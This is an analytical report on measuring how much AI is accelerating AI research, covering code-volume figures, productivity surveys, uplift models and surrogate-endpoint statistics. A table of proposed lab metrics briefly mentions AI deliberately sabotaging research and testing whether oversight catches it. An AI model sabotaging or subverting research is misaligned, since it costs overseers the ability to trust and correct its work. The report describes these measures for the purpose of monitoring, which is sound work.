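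A long horizon on tasks with a clear right answer is weak evidence that a model can decide what to work on. Anthropic tested this ability on 129 moments from real research sessions, chosen because the researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked for a next step. A separate Claude that knew how the session ended then judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's. It preferred Opus 4.5's suggestions 51% of the time in November 2025 and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time in April 2026. On 127 other moments, where the researcher's move was already strong, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The trend across models is informative, but the win rates themselves aren't unless someone also knows how often researchers take wrong turns.

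METR's November update included harder tests of judgement. Models were asked to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing a whole evaluation is closer to a senior researcher's work than picking the next step in a debugging session, which may be why the two sets of results differ so much.

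The share of research led by AI is the newest of the six proxies. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings, so any tendency to overrate Claude's role would inflate the estimate. A share is also hard to convert into uplift. If AI did 26% of the work with no human time and the other 74% took as long as before, a researcher would get through 1 / 0.74, or about 1.35, times as much work. In practice, supervision takes time, which lowers the speedup, and AI helps with work it doesn't lead, which raises it.

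At the far end of the chain are the capability indices. Epoch AI, a research organisation, builds the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by giving each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, then choosing the values that best reproduce all the known scores:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

This lets Epoch AI compare models that took different tests. Its newsletter of 11 November 2026 lists the record score as 174, set by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic's internal version, the AECI, can include models the company has not released.

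Both indices have a problem with units. The forum post *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that benchmark data may only rank models. Suppose three models, released a year apart, score 130, 140 and 150, which looks like steady progress. A scale that kept the same order but scored them 130, 136 and 150 would show progress more than doubling, and there is no reason to prefer either scale based on ranking alone. The ECI's formula sets one scale by assumption. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR's estimate of the rise in pace on Anthropic's index ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis.

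The choice of benchmarks also affects whether an index shows acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Laboratories have deliberately worked on both fields. Computers can check answers automatically in these fields, which makes it easy to use reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts). An index made up mostly of such tasks could accelerate while abilities that are harder to check improve at their old rate.

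### Whether 8 times and 45 times count the same thing

Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code a day (that is, added it to the shared codebase) in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In October, Infobae reported from the company's securities filing that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level.

Elsewhere in the same essay, Anthropic gives the baseline for the first figure as 2021–2025. Output per engineer stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, so using 2024 alone or all four years gives the same multiple, but including 2025 would shrink it somewhat because output had begun to climb by then. The word "typical" is misleading. Kwa points out in a July 2026 post analysing the figure that it is total output divided by the number of active contributors, meaning everyone who wrote any code in the previous twelve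 months. A few people running many AI agents could raise that average while the median engineer's output changed much less.

Both figures appear to measure daily code per engineer relative to 2024, but the growth between them is odd. Output was about 2.5 times the 2024 level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second, so it grew 2.3-fold and then 1.4-fold. The next step would be at least 5.6-fold. Timing explains a little of this, since the second-quarter figure covers only about the first half of the quarter, and Kwa extrapolates to just over 10 times by the end of it.

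Part of the rise in Claude's reported share of code could come from a wider count. Anthropic distinguishes code merged into production from a looser total that includes scripts and experimental code. Claude wrote over 80% of the merged code in May, and company leaders put its share of the looser total at 90% or more. The filing's figure for September, over 90% of code contributions, could be the looser total or the stricter one after four more months of growth.

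If output per engineer is 8 times its 2024 level and Claude writes 80% of it, the remaining 20% equals 1.6 times an engineer's entire 2024 output. If output is 45 times that level and Claude writes 90%, the remainder is 4.5 times. Engineers now mostly direct and review, so they are surely not typing four times as much as before. Either Claude's true share is nearer 98%, or automatically generated files make up much of the remainder, or the counting method has changed. The shared label does not establish that the two figures belong to one series, so a trend line through them isn't justified until Anthropic publishes both on one definition.

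### Where the chain leaks

AI can increase coding activity much more than it increases finished work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), whose research MIT Sloan described in September in *AI boosts worker productivity*, found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. If finished work scaled with coding activity in the same way at Anthropic, 8 times the code would yield about 1.7 times the finished work (8 raised to the power 0.25, since 2.8 to that power is about 1.3). That figure is only an illustration, because it uses the highest estimate for activity and a software release is a different product from a research result.

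Anthropic describes similar losses internally. People now produce code faster than colleagues can review it, and AI-assisted staff come up with far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. Anthropic compares this to Amdahl's law, the computing principle that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole.

Finished work can also overstate researcher uplift, because AI changes which tasks people choose. In April 2026 Claude shipped over 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The supervising engineer thought the work would have taken a person four years, so measured by time saved, the gain was four years of labor. But Anthropic had put off this kind of work for a long time, which suggests that it valued the result at far less than four years of an engineer's salary.

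METR built a survey around this difference and published it in May 2026. Between February and April, it asked 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders, how much AI had increased their speed and, separately, the value of their work. For speed, it asked how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI. For value, it asked three questions: how long it would have taken to deliver equally valuable work without AI, how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, the team would have to hire as a replacement, and what fraction of the value would have remained without AI.

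The median answer was 3 times for speed and ranged from 1.4 to 2 times across the value questions. METR had expected speed to come out higher, because people shift towards tasks that AI has made easy, such as building a data dashboard they would never have built by hand. It did not expect the value questions to disagree with each other. Answers to the "fraction" question should have been roughly the inverse of answers to the "how long" question, but they did not match. The number of copies people named should also have been larger than their gain in working time, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one, but it was not clearly larger.

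Even the value figures may be too high. METR examined seven people who claimed at least tenfold gains on two or more value questions. It could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who know the research on this subject best, gave the lowest answers of any group. In an earlier METR trial, software developers overestimated AI's effect on their working time by an average of 40 percentage points. The sample is also weak because only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

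In Anthropic's best-known survey, a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI, on projects they would have done anyway. Limiting the estimate to those projects removes some of the effect of people shifting towards tasks that AI makes easy. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by Ryan Greenblatt, shows that "4 times" can mean several things. It may mean that AI is as useful as having every employee do everything, including meetings, four times as fast, or as useful as having four times as many employees, which is worth much less. It may also mean only that last week's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI, which is weaker still if AI influenced the choice of tasks. The models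 below use the first meaning, for which Greenblatt guessed that the true figure at Anthropic was about 1.55.

Such ambiguity has already affected a safety judgement. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research, and relied partly on a survey of staff who used the model. METR reviewed that section and thought the survey provided little evidence either way. It criticised the small sample, coarse answer options and question framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

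METR recommends that later surveys ask about value instead of speed, and that they ask managers or people who study productivity instead of the individuals concerned. That should reduce the error, but the survey would still measure researcher uplift, not the research speed-up.

### From code to researcher uplift

Kwa tried to follow the chain with numbers, starting from Anthropic's eightfold rise in code. In the model, a researcher's output Y depends on the amount of code, c, and the amount of everything else, o, such as thinking, reading and talking to colleagues:

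Y = c^β × o^(1−β)

Economists call this a Cobb-Douglas production function. The exponent β is the share of working time that researchers spent on code before AI. If code rises by a factor M and everything else stays the same, the researcher uplift U is

U = M^β

With M = 8 and β = 0.5, U is 2.83. To convert U into a research speed-up, Kwa uses another exponent from Greenblatt, who guesses that research progress depends on labour to the power 0.55 and on compute for experiments to the power 0.45. AI assistance does not add compute, so the speed-up is 2.83^0.55, or 1.77.

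These figures treat each new line of code as equal to an old one, but AI may simply write longer code. Kwa's only data on this come from ten developers in METR's early-2025 trial, who wrote about 1.83 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Dividing 8 by 1.83 leaves 4.4 times the code, which gives an uplift of about 2.1 and a speed-up of about 1.5. The 95% interval for wordiness runs from 1.22 to 2.57, which gives an uplift from 2.6 down to 1.8. Kwa doubts that wordiness accounts for much more than a factor of 2, because AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code when output was at 2.5 times the baseline, so a change from human to AI style cannot explain much of the rise from there to 8.

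Another possible objection is that code and other research work may not combine as the formula assumes. Extra code adds almost nothing if researchers are mostly waiting for ideas, but it adds much more if it can replace thought, for instance by letting them try every option instead of choosing one. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. A low σ means that each kind of work is of little use without the other, and a high σ means that one can readily replace the other. The Cobb-Douglas formula assumes σ = 1.

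Surprisingly, σ hardly changes the estimated uplift. If σ is low, extra code does researchers little good, so they shift time from coding to other work as coding gets faster. Total code can then rise eightfold only if AI has made each hour of coding vastly more productive. If σ is high, extra code is worth more and researchers spend more time coding, so a much smaller gain per hour is enough to produce 8 times the code. The lower value of the code in the first case nearly offsets the larger gain in productivity.

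They come out so close partly by luck. For σ near 1, Kwa shows that

change in ln U ≈ β(1 − β) × [(ln M)²/2 − ln M] × (σ − 1)

The square bracket is zero when ln M = 2, or M is about 7.4, which happens to be close to 8. At M = 45 the bracket is about 3.4, and the estimate is no longer stable. Kwa's full equations, with β = 0.5, give the following results for both of Anthropic's figures.

| σ | Coding speed per hour, M = 8 | Uplift, M = 8 | Coding speed per hour, M = 45 | Uplift, M = 45 |
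|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 2.7 | 550 times | 3.7 |
| 1 | 8 times | 2.8 | 45 times | 6.7 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 2.9 | 23 times | 12.2 |

With the third-quarter figure, the speed-up could be from about 2-fold to 4-fold. A 550-fold gain in coding speed is hard to believe, which counts against the lowest estimate, but only if the 45 and the 8 refer to the same kind of code. As code volume has grown, it has become a less informative measure of uplift.

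Even if M is 8, the estimated uplift depends on other assumptions. Kwa chose β = 0.5 because it was roughly the median of the values people considered reasonable when asked. A β of 0.3 would give an uplift of 1.9, and a β of 0.7 would give 4.3. Another assumption is that people divide their time in whatever way most helps research. Someone sure that code cannot replace thinking could instead conclude from the eightfold rise that researchers are writing too much code, perhaps because it has become fun.

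Some AI-written code works but matters little. If AI helps far more with low-stakes code than with high-stakes code, Kwa's estimate of uplift falls to between 2.3 and 2.7, or between 1.8 and 2.1 after the correction for wordiness. Nate Rush, a colleague at METR, would discount the estimate further, suggesting that AI code may be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it may have very little value. That would leave roughly 2.5 times as much useful code, for an uplift of 1.6 and a speed-up of 1.3. Kwa's central estimate of uplift is about 2.5, counting only AI's help with code. If AI also made other work 1.3 times as productive, the basic estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2.

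### From researcher uplift to a doubled pace

By the second formula, a laboratory would need an uplift of 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5 times, to double its pace. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who also works at METR, assumes a doubled pace of capability progress and infers that AI must be giving researchers an uplift of roughly 10 times.

Cotra's argument has three steps. First, AI assistance speeds up algorithmic progress but not the growth of training runs, so doubling the total pace requires algorithmic progress to speed up by more than 2 times, perhaps 2.5 to 3. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it. Second, finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has an exponent of 0.5, so the uplift to labour must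 be the square of the speedup in algorithmic progress, or 4 to 9 times. Third, faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace for months takes more and more uplift, which brings the estimate to about 10 times.

| Estimate | Required rise in algorithmic progress | Exponent on labour | Allows for ideas running out | Uplift needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa | 2 times | 0.55 | No | 3.5 |
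| Greenblatt | 2.5 times | 0.55 | No | 5.3 |
| Cotra | 2 to 3 times | 0.5 | Yes | About 10 |

The choice between 0.5 and 0.55 hardly matters, since it moves Kwa's answer only from 3.5 to 4. The main disagreement is over whether growth in training compute counts as part of the pace. Kwa applies the exponent to research and makes no adjustment for compute growth. Greenblatt, who supplied the exponent, attributes a third of AI progress to larger training runs. With that split, an uplift of 2.83 makes total progress about 1.5 times as fast rather than 1.77, and the figure corrected for wordiness falls from 1.5 to 1.3.

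Anthropic's threshold concerns aggregate capabilities, so training compute has to count, and an uplift of 3.5 is too low for that outcome even if Kwa's other assumptions hold. With an exponent of 0.55, tripling algorithmic progress, as in Anthropic's worked example, would require an uplift of 7.4.

Cotra's last step complicates setting a trigger because, if ideas get harder to find, the same uplift produces less acceleration over time. An uplift of 5 might double the pace in its first month but fall short of that a year later, so a trigger set at a fixed uplift would not always indicate the same acceleration.

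No experiment has tested whether uplift rises with code volume as M^β, or how a laboratory's pace responds to uplift. The exponents are informed guesses, and the results are sensitive to them. Greenblatt considers any labour exponent from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. Doubling the pace takes an uplift of 3.7 at an exponent of 0.7 and 21 at 0.3. In April 2026 Anthropic estimated that doubling its pace would take about ten times the uplift it then observed, which would mean an uplift of about 40 if the staff poll is the starting point. Greenblatt was very sceptical of the estimate.

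Cotra notes that the estimate of 10 fits informal reports from Anthropic staff, who now put their uplift from internal models at about 12 times. This is weak support, because Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain and METR's survey work suggests that such reports tend to be too high. Kwa's formula with the third-quarter code figure gives a range of 3.7 to 12, which includes 10 but is also consistent with many other estimates.

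A more elaborate model of the same links has already produced a forecast that looks badly wrong. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, simulates how AI assistance feeds back into AI progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from METR's assessment that AI now makes progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model gave a chance of under 4% that acceleration would reach that level by November. They looked for the cause of the mismatch but could not settle on one. The estimate of 1.7 could itself be wrong.

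### What else a laboratory could record

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen metrics covering the extent of automation, the pace of progress, and whether people can still oversee the work.

| Group | Metrics | A main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | AI performance on research tasks; AI alone compared with people and mixed teams; whether oversight catches deliberate sabotage; tests for misaligned behaviour; yearly gains in compute efficiency | Test tasks are tidier than real research, and models soon master them |
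| Surveys | Staff views on AI use and productivity; AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Answers are subjective, and staff may play down AI's role in decisions |
| Operations | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI-produced work; incidents in which AI subverts research | Hours do not show quality, and some defects and incidents go unnoticed |
| Organisation | Number of researchers and spread of their performance; how the company divides its computing power; capital's share of research spending; what AI may do without approval | Headcount and spending also change for other reasons |

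Some of these metrics can move in misleading directions. Automation should eventually reduce the number of researchers, but AI may first make each one more valuable, so a laboratory could keep hiring until full automation. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend reading the metrics together. They also expect companies to treat some metrics as sensitive, and suggest sharing those only with auditors or governments.

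Several of the metrics would replace guesses in the models above. Compute efficiency, the reduction in computing power needed to reach a fixed score, is the closest to a direct measure of algorithmic progress, the middle step in Cotra's argument. However, it cannot show whether AI or people found the improvements. Defect records would help discount code that does not work.

Time records would probably help most. Kwa had to guess what share of their time researchers once spent on code and how readily code replaces other work. If the third-quarter figure is 45, an uplift of 3.7 implies that researchers now spend about 4% of their time coding, and an uplift of 12 implies about 96%. A few weeks of time logs could distinguish these cases if they separated directing and reviewing AI's code from other work. Chan and colleagues rate the idea as moderately feasible. Someone would have to write software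 that tracks what is on staff's screens, and staff would have to accept it.

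## Testing a proxy within one experiment

An experiment could replace some of these guesses with measurements. Suppose a laboratory gives a random half of its researchers an AI model for three months, while the others work without one. It records how much code each person writes and how much research progress each makes. With both measurements for the same people, the laboratory can check whether code volume would have been an adequate proxy for progress.

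Statisticians write Z for the treatment (here 1 with AI access and 0 without), S for the surrogate (code volume) and T for the true outcome (research progress). T has to be the progress of a person or a team, so an experiment like this can validate a proxy for researcher uplift but can't, by itself, validate one for the research speed-up.

### Prentice's criteria

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, defined a surrogate as a measure for which a test for any treatment effect is also a valid test for an effect on the true outcome. In symbols:

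f(S | Z) = f(S) if and only if f(T | Z) = f(T)

Here f(S) is the distribution of code volume across everyone in the experiment, and f(S | Z) is its distribution within one group. In words, AI access leaves code volume unchanged exactly when it leaves research progress unchanged.

One experiment shows only one combination of effects, so it can't confirm an "if and only if". Statisticians check four conditions instead, which Buyse and Molenberghs (1998), in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, set out as follows:

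1. AI access changes research progress: f(T | Z) ≠ f(T).
2. AI access changes code volume: f(S | Z) ≠ f(S).
3. Code volume is associated with progress: f(T | S) ≠ f(T).
4. Among people who write the same amount of code, AI access makes no further difference to progress: f(T | S, Z) = f(T | S).

The fourth condition does most of the work. It is convenient to call it full capture, because it means that the proxy captures the whole effect of the treatment on the outcome. To see why it matters, write each group's progress as an average over the amounts of code its members produce:

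f(T | Z) = ∫ f(T | S, Z) f(S | Z) dS

Under full capture, the first term inside the integral is f(T | S), which is the same for both groups. If AI access also doesn't change code volume, nothing on the right-hand side depends on Z, so progress can't depend on it either. Any effect of AI on progress must therefore show up in code volume, as an alarm requires.

The guarantee does not run the other way, as *Does the Prentice criterion validate surrogate endpoints?* points out. Buyse and Molenberghs construct artificial data in which full capture holds and the treatment clearly changes the proxy, yet the outcome stays where it was. Here are their numbers, relabelled as 500 research projects in each group:

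| Code volume | Chance that a project succeeds | Projects without AI | Projects with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 50 | 150 |
| Medium | 50% | 300 | 100 |
| High | 80% | 150 | 250 |

AI has produced many more high-volume projects, but also more low-volume ones, and 280 of the 500 projects succeed in both groups. The guarantee does not cover this case, so a safety trigger that relied on it would raise a false alarm.

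### Why full capture is hard to meet and easy to pass

Code volume is unlikely to capture AI's full effect on research progress, since AI can also suggest a better experiment or spot a flaw in a result. It also fails to capture the full effect if AI changes how much a line of code contributes, so that 5,000 lines written with AI go with a different amount of progress than 5,000 written without it.

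Prentice met a similar difficulty in trials of breast cancer screening, where the candidate proxy for death from the disease was a diagnosis of advanced cancer. The definition of "advanced" had to be broad enough that women outside it ran almost no risk of dying of it, but narrow enough that women inside it ran the same risk whether or not they had been in the screening programme. A laboratory faces the same conflict when it decides which code to count. If it counts only merged production code, it misses the scripts that let researchers run experiments faster, but if it counts everything, the average line probably means something different once AI is writing it.

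Prentice's definition allows the proxy to be a set of measurements, so a laboratory could combine code volume with, say, the number of experiments each person finished. The combined proxy would capture some of the treatment's effect that code volume alone misses. Still, the Institute for Progress describes Prentice's criteria as too rigid in practice, since a proxy rarely captures a treatment's whole effect.

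Although this criterion is demanding, a proxy can easily pass it in a weak experiment. The usual test adjusts for the proxy and checks whether the treatment still has a statistically significant effect on the outcome. A significant remaining effect is evidence against the proxy, but a non-significant one may mean either that the proxy captures the whole effect or that the experiment was too small to detect the rest.

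Buyse and Molenberghs show this with a real trial of interferon in 190 patients with macular degeneration, an eye disease that gradually destroys central vision. The outcome was losing at least three lines on a sight chart within a year, and the proxy was losing at least two lines within six months. Interferon turned out to do harm, multiplying the odds of the outcome by 1.93 and the odds of the proxy by 2.01. The proxy also strongly predicted the outcome. Adjusting for the proxy reduced the outcome's odds ratio to 1.44, which was no longer significant (p = 0.34). The proxy therefore passed all four tests, but by the best estimate it accounted for less than half of the drug's effect.

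### The proportion explained

That estimate comes from a measure introduced by Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992), in *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases*. They proposed estimating how much of the effect the proxy accounts for:

proportion explained = 1 − β_S/β

Here β is the total effect of the treatment on the outcome, and β_S is the effect that remains when the proxy is held fixed, usually by adding it to the same regression. If the proxy captures the whole effect, β_S is zero and the proportion is 1. Freedman and colleagues would call a proxy validated only if the lower end of the proportion's 95% interval were above some chosen level, such as 0.5 or 0.75.

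In an invented experiment, AI access raises a score for research progress by 0.40 (standard error 0.15). With code volume held fixed, the effect is 0.10 (standard error 0.14). Both estimates come from the same people, so their errors tend to go in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.9. The proportion explained is 1 − 0.10/0.40 = 0.75, so code volume looks like a good proxy.

The uncertainty is another matter. The usual approximation, known as the delta method, gives

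standard error = √(0.14² + 0.25² × 0.15² − 2 × 0.25 × 0.9 × 0.14 × 0.15) / 0.40 ≈ 0.27

where 0.25 is the ratio β_S/β. The 95% interval therefore runs from about 0.22 to 1.28. Code volume might account for a fifth of AI's effect or for all of it, so the experiment settles nothing. The delta method is also unreliable when the denominator is as uncertain as it is here. Fieller's method, which Buyse and Molenberghs prefer for ratios, gives 0.40 to 2.48.

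Real trials have done no better.

| Experiment | Total effect, in standard errors | Proportion explained | 95% interval (Fieller) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented AI experiment | 2.7 | 0.75 | 0.40 to 2.48 |
| Cholesterol drug and heart disease, 3,806 men | 2.1 | 0.50 | 0.07 to 5.91 |
| Interferon and eyesight, 190 patients | 2.2 | 0.45 | −0.30 to 4.35 |
| The same eye trial with every count multiplied by ten (hypothetical) | 7.0 | 0.45 | 0.22 to 0.75 |

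Freedman and colleagues used the cholesterol trial as their example, which followed patients for an average of 7.4 years. They concluded that useful precision requires a total effect at least four times its standard error. At four standard errors, and with a correlation of 0.9 between the two estimates, a proxy that truly explained the whole effect would have a 92% chance of being shown to explain at least half of it, but only a 25% chance of being shown to explain at least three quarters. By the same formula, those chances were about 62% and 13% in the invented experiment, which would need 2.25 times as many researchers to reach four standard errors.

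The Fieller interval is unbounded if the total effect is not significantly different from zero. So if researchers can't tell from an experiment whether AI helped research, they also can't tell what share of the help went through code.

More data would not fix the measure's other faults. The proportion depends on the scale used. In an example from Freedman and colleagues, the same results give 0.50 on one standard risk scale and 0.73 on another. Noise in the proxy also lowers the proportion. A single cholesterol reading only roughly indicates a person's cholesterol over seven years, so adjusting for it removes only part of the effect that occurs through cholesterol. Three months of code counts would be a similarly noisy record of how a person works.

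The worst fault for code volume appears in a formula that Buyse and Molenberghs derive for normally distributed measures on standardised scales:

proportion explained = ρ × α/β

Here α is the treatment's effect on the proxy, and ρ is the correlation between proxy and outcome among people with the same treatment. Suppose code volume is only weakly correlated with progress, with ρ = 0.25, but AI raises code volume four times as much as it raises progress. The proportion explained is then 0.25 × 4 = 1, so code volume appears to be a perfect proxy. If AI raised code volume eight times as much as progress, the proportion would be 2. Padding the code therefore makes the proxy look better on this test until the proportion exceeds 1, which is impossible for a true proportion.

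Buyse and Molenberghs recommend reporting the two ingredients separately. The adjusted association (ρ in the formula) measures how well the proxy predicts the outcome for individuals, and the relative effect, β/α, measures how much the outcome changes for a given change in the proxy. The relative effect is more useful for a trigger, but a single experiment estimates it poorly too. In the eye trial it was 0.94, with an interval from 0.20 to 3.15.

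### Why holding the proxy fixed can mislead

Even a huge experiment could give a wrong estimate of the proportion explained, because having AI partly determines how much code people write. Randomisation makes the two groups alike at the start, but the people who later write 4,000 lines with AI may still differ from those who write 4,000 lines without it.

Suppose half the researchers are strong and half are average, and code volume has no effect on progress. AI doubles everyone's code volume and, through better advice, adds one unit to everyone's progress.

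| Researcher | Lines without AI | Progress without AI | Lines with AI | Progress with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 2,000 | 3 | 4,000 | 4 |
| Strong | 4,000 | 6 | 8,000 | 7 |

Both groups include people who wrote 4,000 lines, but they share no other volume. At 4,000 lines, people with AI made 4 units of progress and people without it made 6, so AI appears to reduce progress when code volume is held fixed. The proportion explained is 1 − (−2)/1 = 3, although the true share of AI's effect that runs through code is zero. The estimate is wrong because it compares average researchers with AI to strong researchers without it.

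Gilbert and Hudgens, in *Evaluating Causal Effect Predictiveness of Candidate Surrogate Endpoints*, call such a comparison a net effect, because it mixes the treatment's effect with differences between the people. Adjusting for skill would help in principle. Wolfson and Henn (2014), in *Hard, harder, hardest*, note that such adjustment is often difficult in medicine because researchers understand new biomarkers too poorly to know what to adjust for. Adjustment has a further problem in the invented case, where nobody with AI wrote the same amount of code as an equally skilled person without it. If AI multiplies code volume by eight, a real laboratory may also find almost no overlap, and "holding code fixed" would then require extrapolating beyond the data.

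### Two causal repairs

Causal mediation analysis replaces the faulty comparison with a hypothetical one. Write S(1) and S(0) for the amount of code a given person would produce with and without AI, and T(z, s) for that person's progress with AI access z and code volume s. The total effect then splits into two parts:

- indirect effect = average of T(1, S(1)) − T(1, S(0))
- direct effect = average of T(1, S(0)) − T(0, S(0))

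The direct effect is what AI would add if a person had it but produced only as much code as they would have without it. The indirect effect is the further gain when code volume rises to its level with AI. The indirect effect divided by the total effect is a causal version of the proportion explained.

Nobody observes T(1, S(0)), so researchers must infer it from other people. This assumes that no unmeasured factor influences both code volume and progress, and that AI access does not itself alter any factor that influences both. Unmeasured differences in skill, project difficulty or the helpfulness of managers would each break the first part of the assumption, and researchers cannot use the data to rule them out. AI access breaks the second part by changing which projects people choose, which affects both their code and their progress. A laboratory could randomise code volume as well, but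 telling people to write more code would also change what they write. *Methods in causal inference. Part 2*, which traces causal mediation to work by Robins and Greenland in 1992, warns that results from ordinary statistical mediation are "typically uninterpretable".

Principal stratification groups people by the pair S(1) and S(0), the code volume they would produce with and without AI, so it doesn't require imagining a forced change in the proxy. Frangakis and Rubin proposed it in 2002, and Gilbert and Hudgens turned it into a practical method in 2008. Comparing people with and without AI within a group is fair because the pair, like age, describes a person before treatment.

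A good proxy has to meet two conditions. If the proxy is code volume, AI should have no effect, on average, on the progress of people whose code volume it would leave unchanged (causal necessity). It should also affect the progress of people whose code volume it would change by more than some amount (causal sufficiency). Necessity is more important for an alarm, because without it AI could speed up progress without changing code volume, and the speed-up could go unnoticed.

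But a trial normally shows only one member of each pair. Gilbert and Hudgens infer the other from a measurement, taken before the trial, that predicts how a person's proxy will respond to treatment. In an HIV vaccine trial, for example, a person's antibody response to a rabies vaccine might predict their response to the HIV vaccine. The method relies on the untestable assumption that this predictor gives no further information about the outcome once the response to treatment is known. That is plausible for rabies antibodies, since rabies is not sexually transmitted. The assumption would be much harder for a laboratory to satisfy. The obvious predictor of how much code someone will write with a new model is how much they wrote with the last one, but that also reflects skill, which affects progress directly.

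Gilbert and Hudgens also found an easier case. Hardly anyone given a placebo has antibodies to HIV, so S(0) is practically the same for everybody, and only S(1) is missing. The share of research led by AI fits this pattern because it is zero for anyone without AI, whereas code volume varies widely among people without AI. A laboratory trying this method would therefore do better to start with that share than with code volume, though the untestable assumption remains.

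A programmer can do one task with AI and the next without it, whereas a patient in a drug trial can't usually take both the drug and the placebo for the same heart attack. With enough tasks per person, researchers could estimate both S(1) and S(0) for each programmer and check directly whether those whose code volume rose most also gained most.

### METR's developer trial

The best-known trial of this kind is already dated, since it tested tools from the first half of 2025. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a METR study, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers. Each developer listed real tasks, averaging two hours, on a project they knew well and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to either allow or prohibit AI use. The developers finished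 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without.

The main strength of the design was that the developers defined their tasks before the coin flip. Becker and colleagues then measured how long the tasks took to finish. Several earlier studies had found that AI raised output by 14% to 51%, but they measured output with proxies such as lines of code or code submissions. AI can raise these counts by making code longer or splitting work into smaller pieces.

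Tasks took 19% longer when developers were allowed to use AI. Before starting, the developers had expected AI to cut the time tasks took by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists had predicted a cut of 39%, and machine-learning experts 38%. Screen recordings showed that when AI was allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share prompting, waiting, checking the results and sitting idle.

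In the trial, Z is permission to use AI, T is the time per task, and there are two candidate proxies. One is developers' beliefs about how AI affected their speed, which fails because the believed and measured effects had opposite signs. This proxy had looked promising because developers could tell long tasks from short ones. Their forecasts of how long each task would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI.

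The other candidate is code volume, and the four criteria apply to it as follows.

- AI changed the outcome. The slowdown had a 95% interval from 2% to 39%, which puts it about 2.2 standard errors from zero.
- Whether AI changed code volume depends on the analysis. Becker and colleagues found 47% more lines per hour of forecast work, which was not significant (p = 0.16). Kwa's later comparison found a larger, significant rise.
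- Code volume probably goes with time taken, since bigger tasks tend to need more code.
- Full capture is out of reach. With a total effect of 2.2 standard errors, any estimate of the proportion explained would be about as vague as those from the heart and eye trials.

If a much larger trial had found that the extra lines fully accounted for the extra time, code volume would have met all four criteria. A company that treated more code as a sign of faster work would still have been wrong, because Prentice's criteria test whether effects exist, not which direction they go. Statisticians call it the surrogate paradox when a treatment improves a proxy that is associated with better outcomes but makes the outcome itself worse. Some of the extra code may also have been extra work, if developers did more on a task because AI made it easy. Becker and colleagues found mixed evidence on this.

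The slowdown applied to a narrow setting. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and the developers had worked on them for about five years, so they often had knowledge of the code that the AI lacked. By contrast, *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which 96 Google engineers were asked to complete a complex task, and estimates that AI features cut the time by about 21%, with a wide interval. The trial also measured tools that are now obsolete, but it showed that a large company can run such an experiment on its own staff.

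### The attempt to repeat it

In August 2025, METR began a larger trial in which 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI (95% interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so the data could not validate any proxy under Prentice's first criterion.

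METR did not trust the estimates because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. Another finished none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse.

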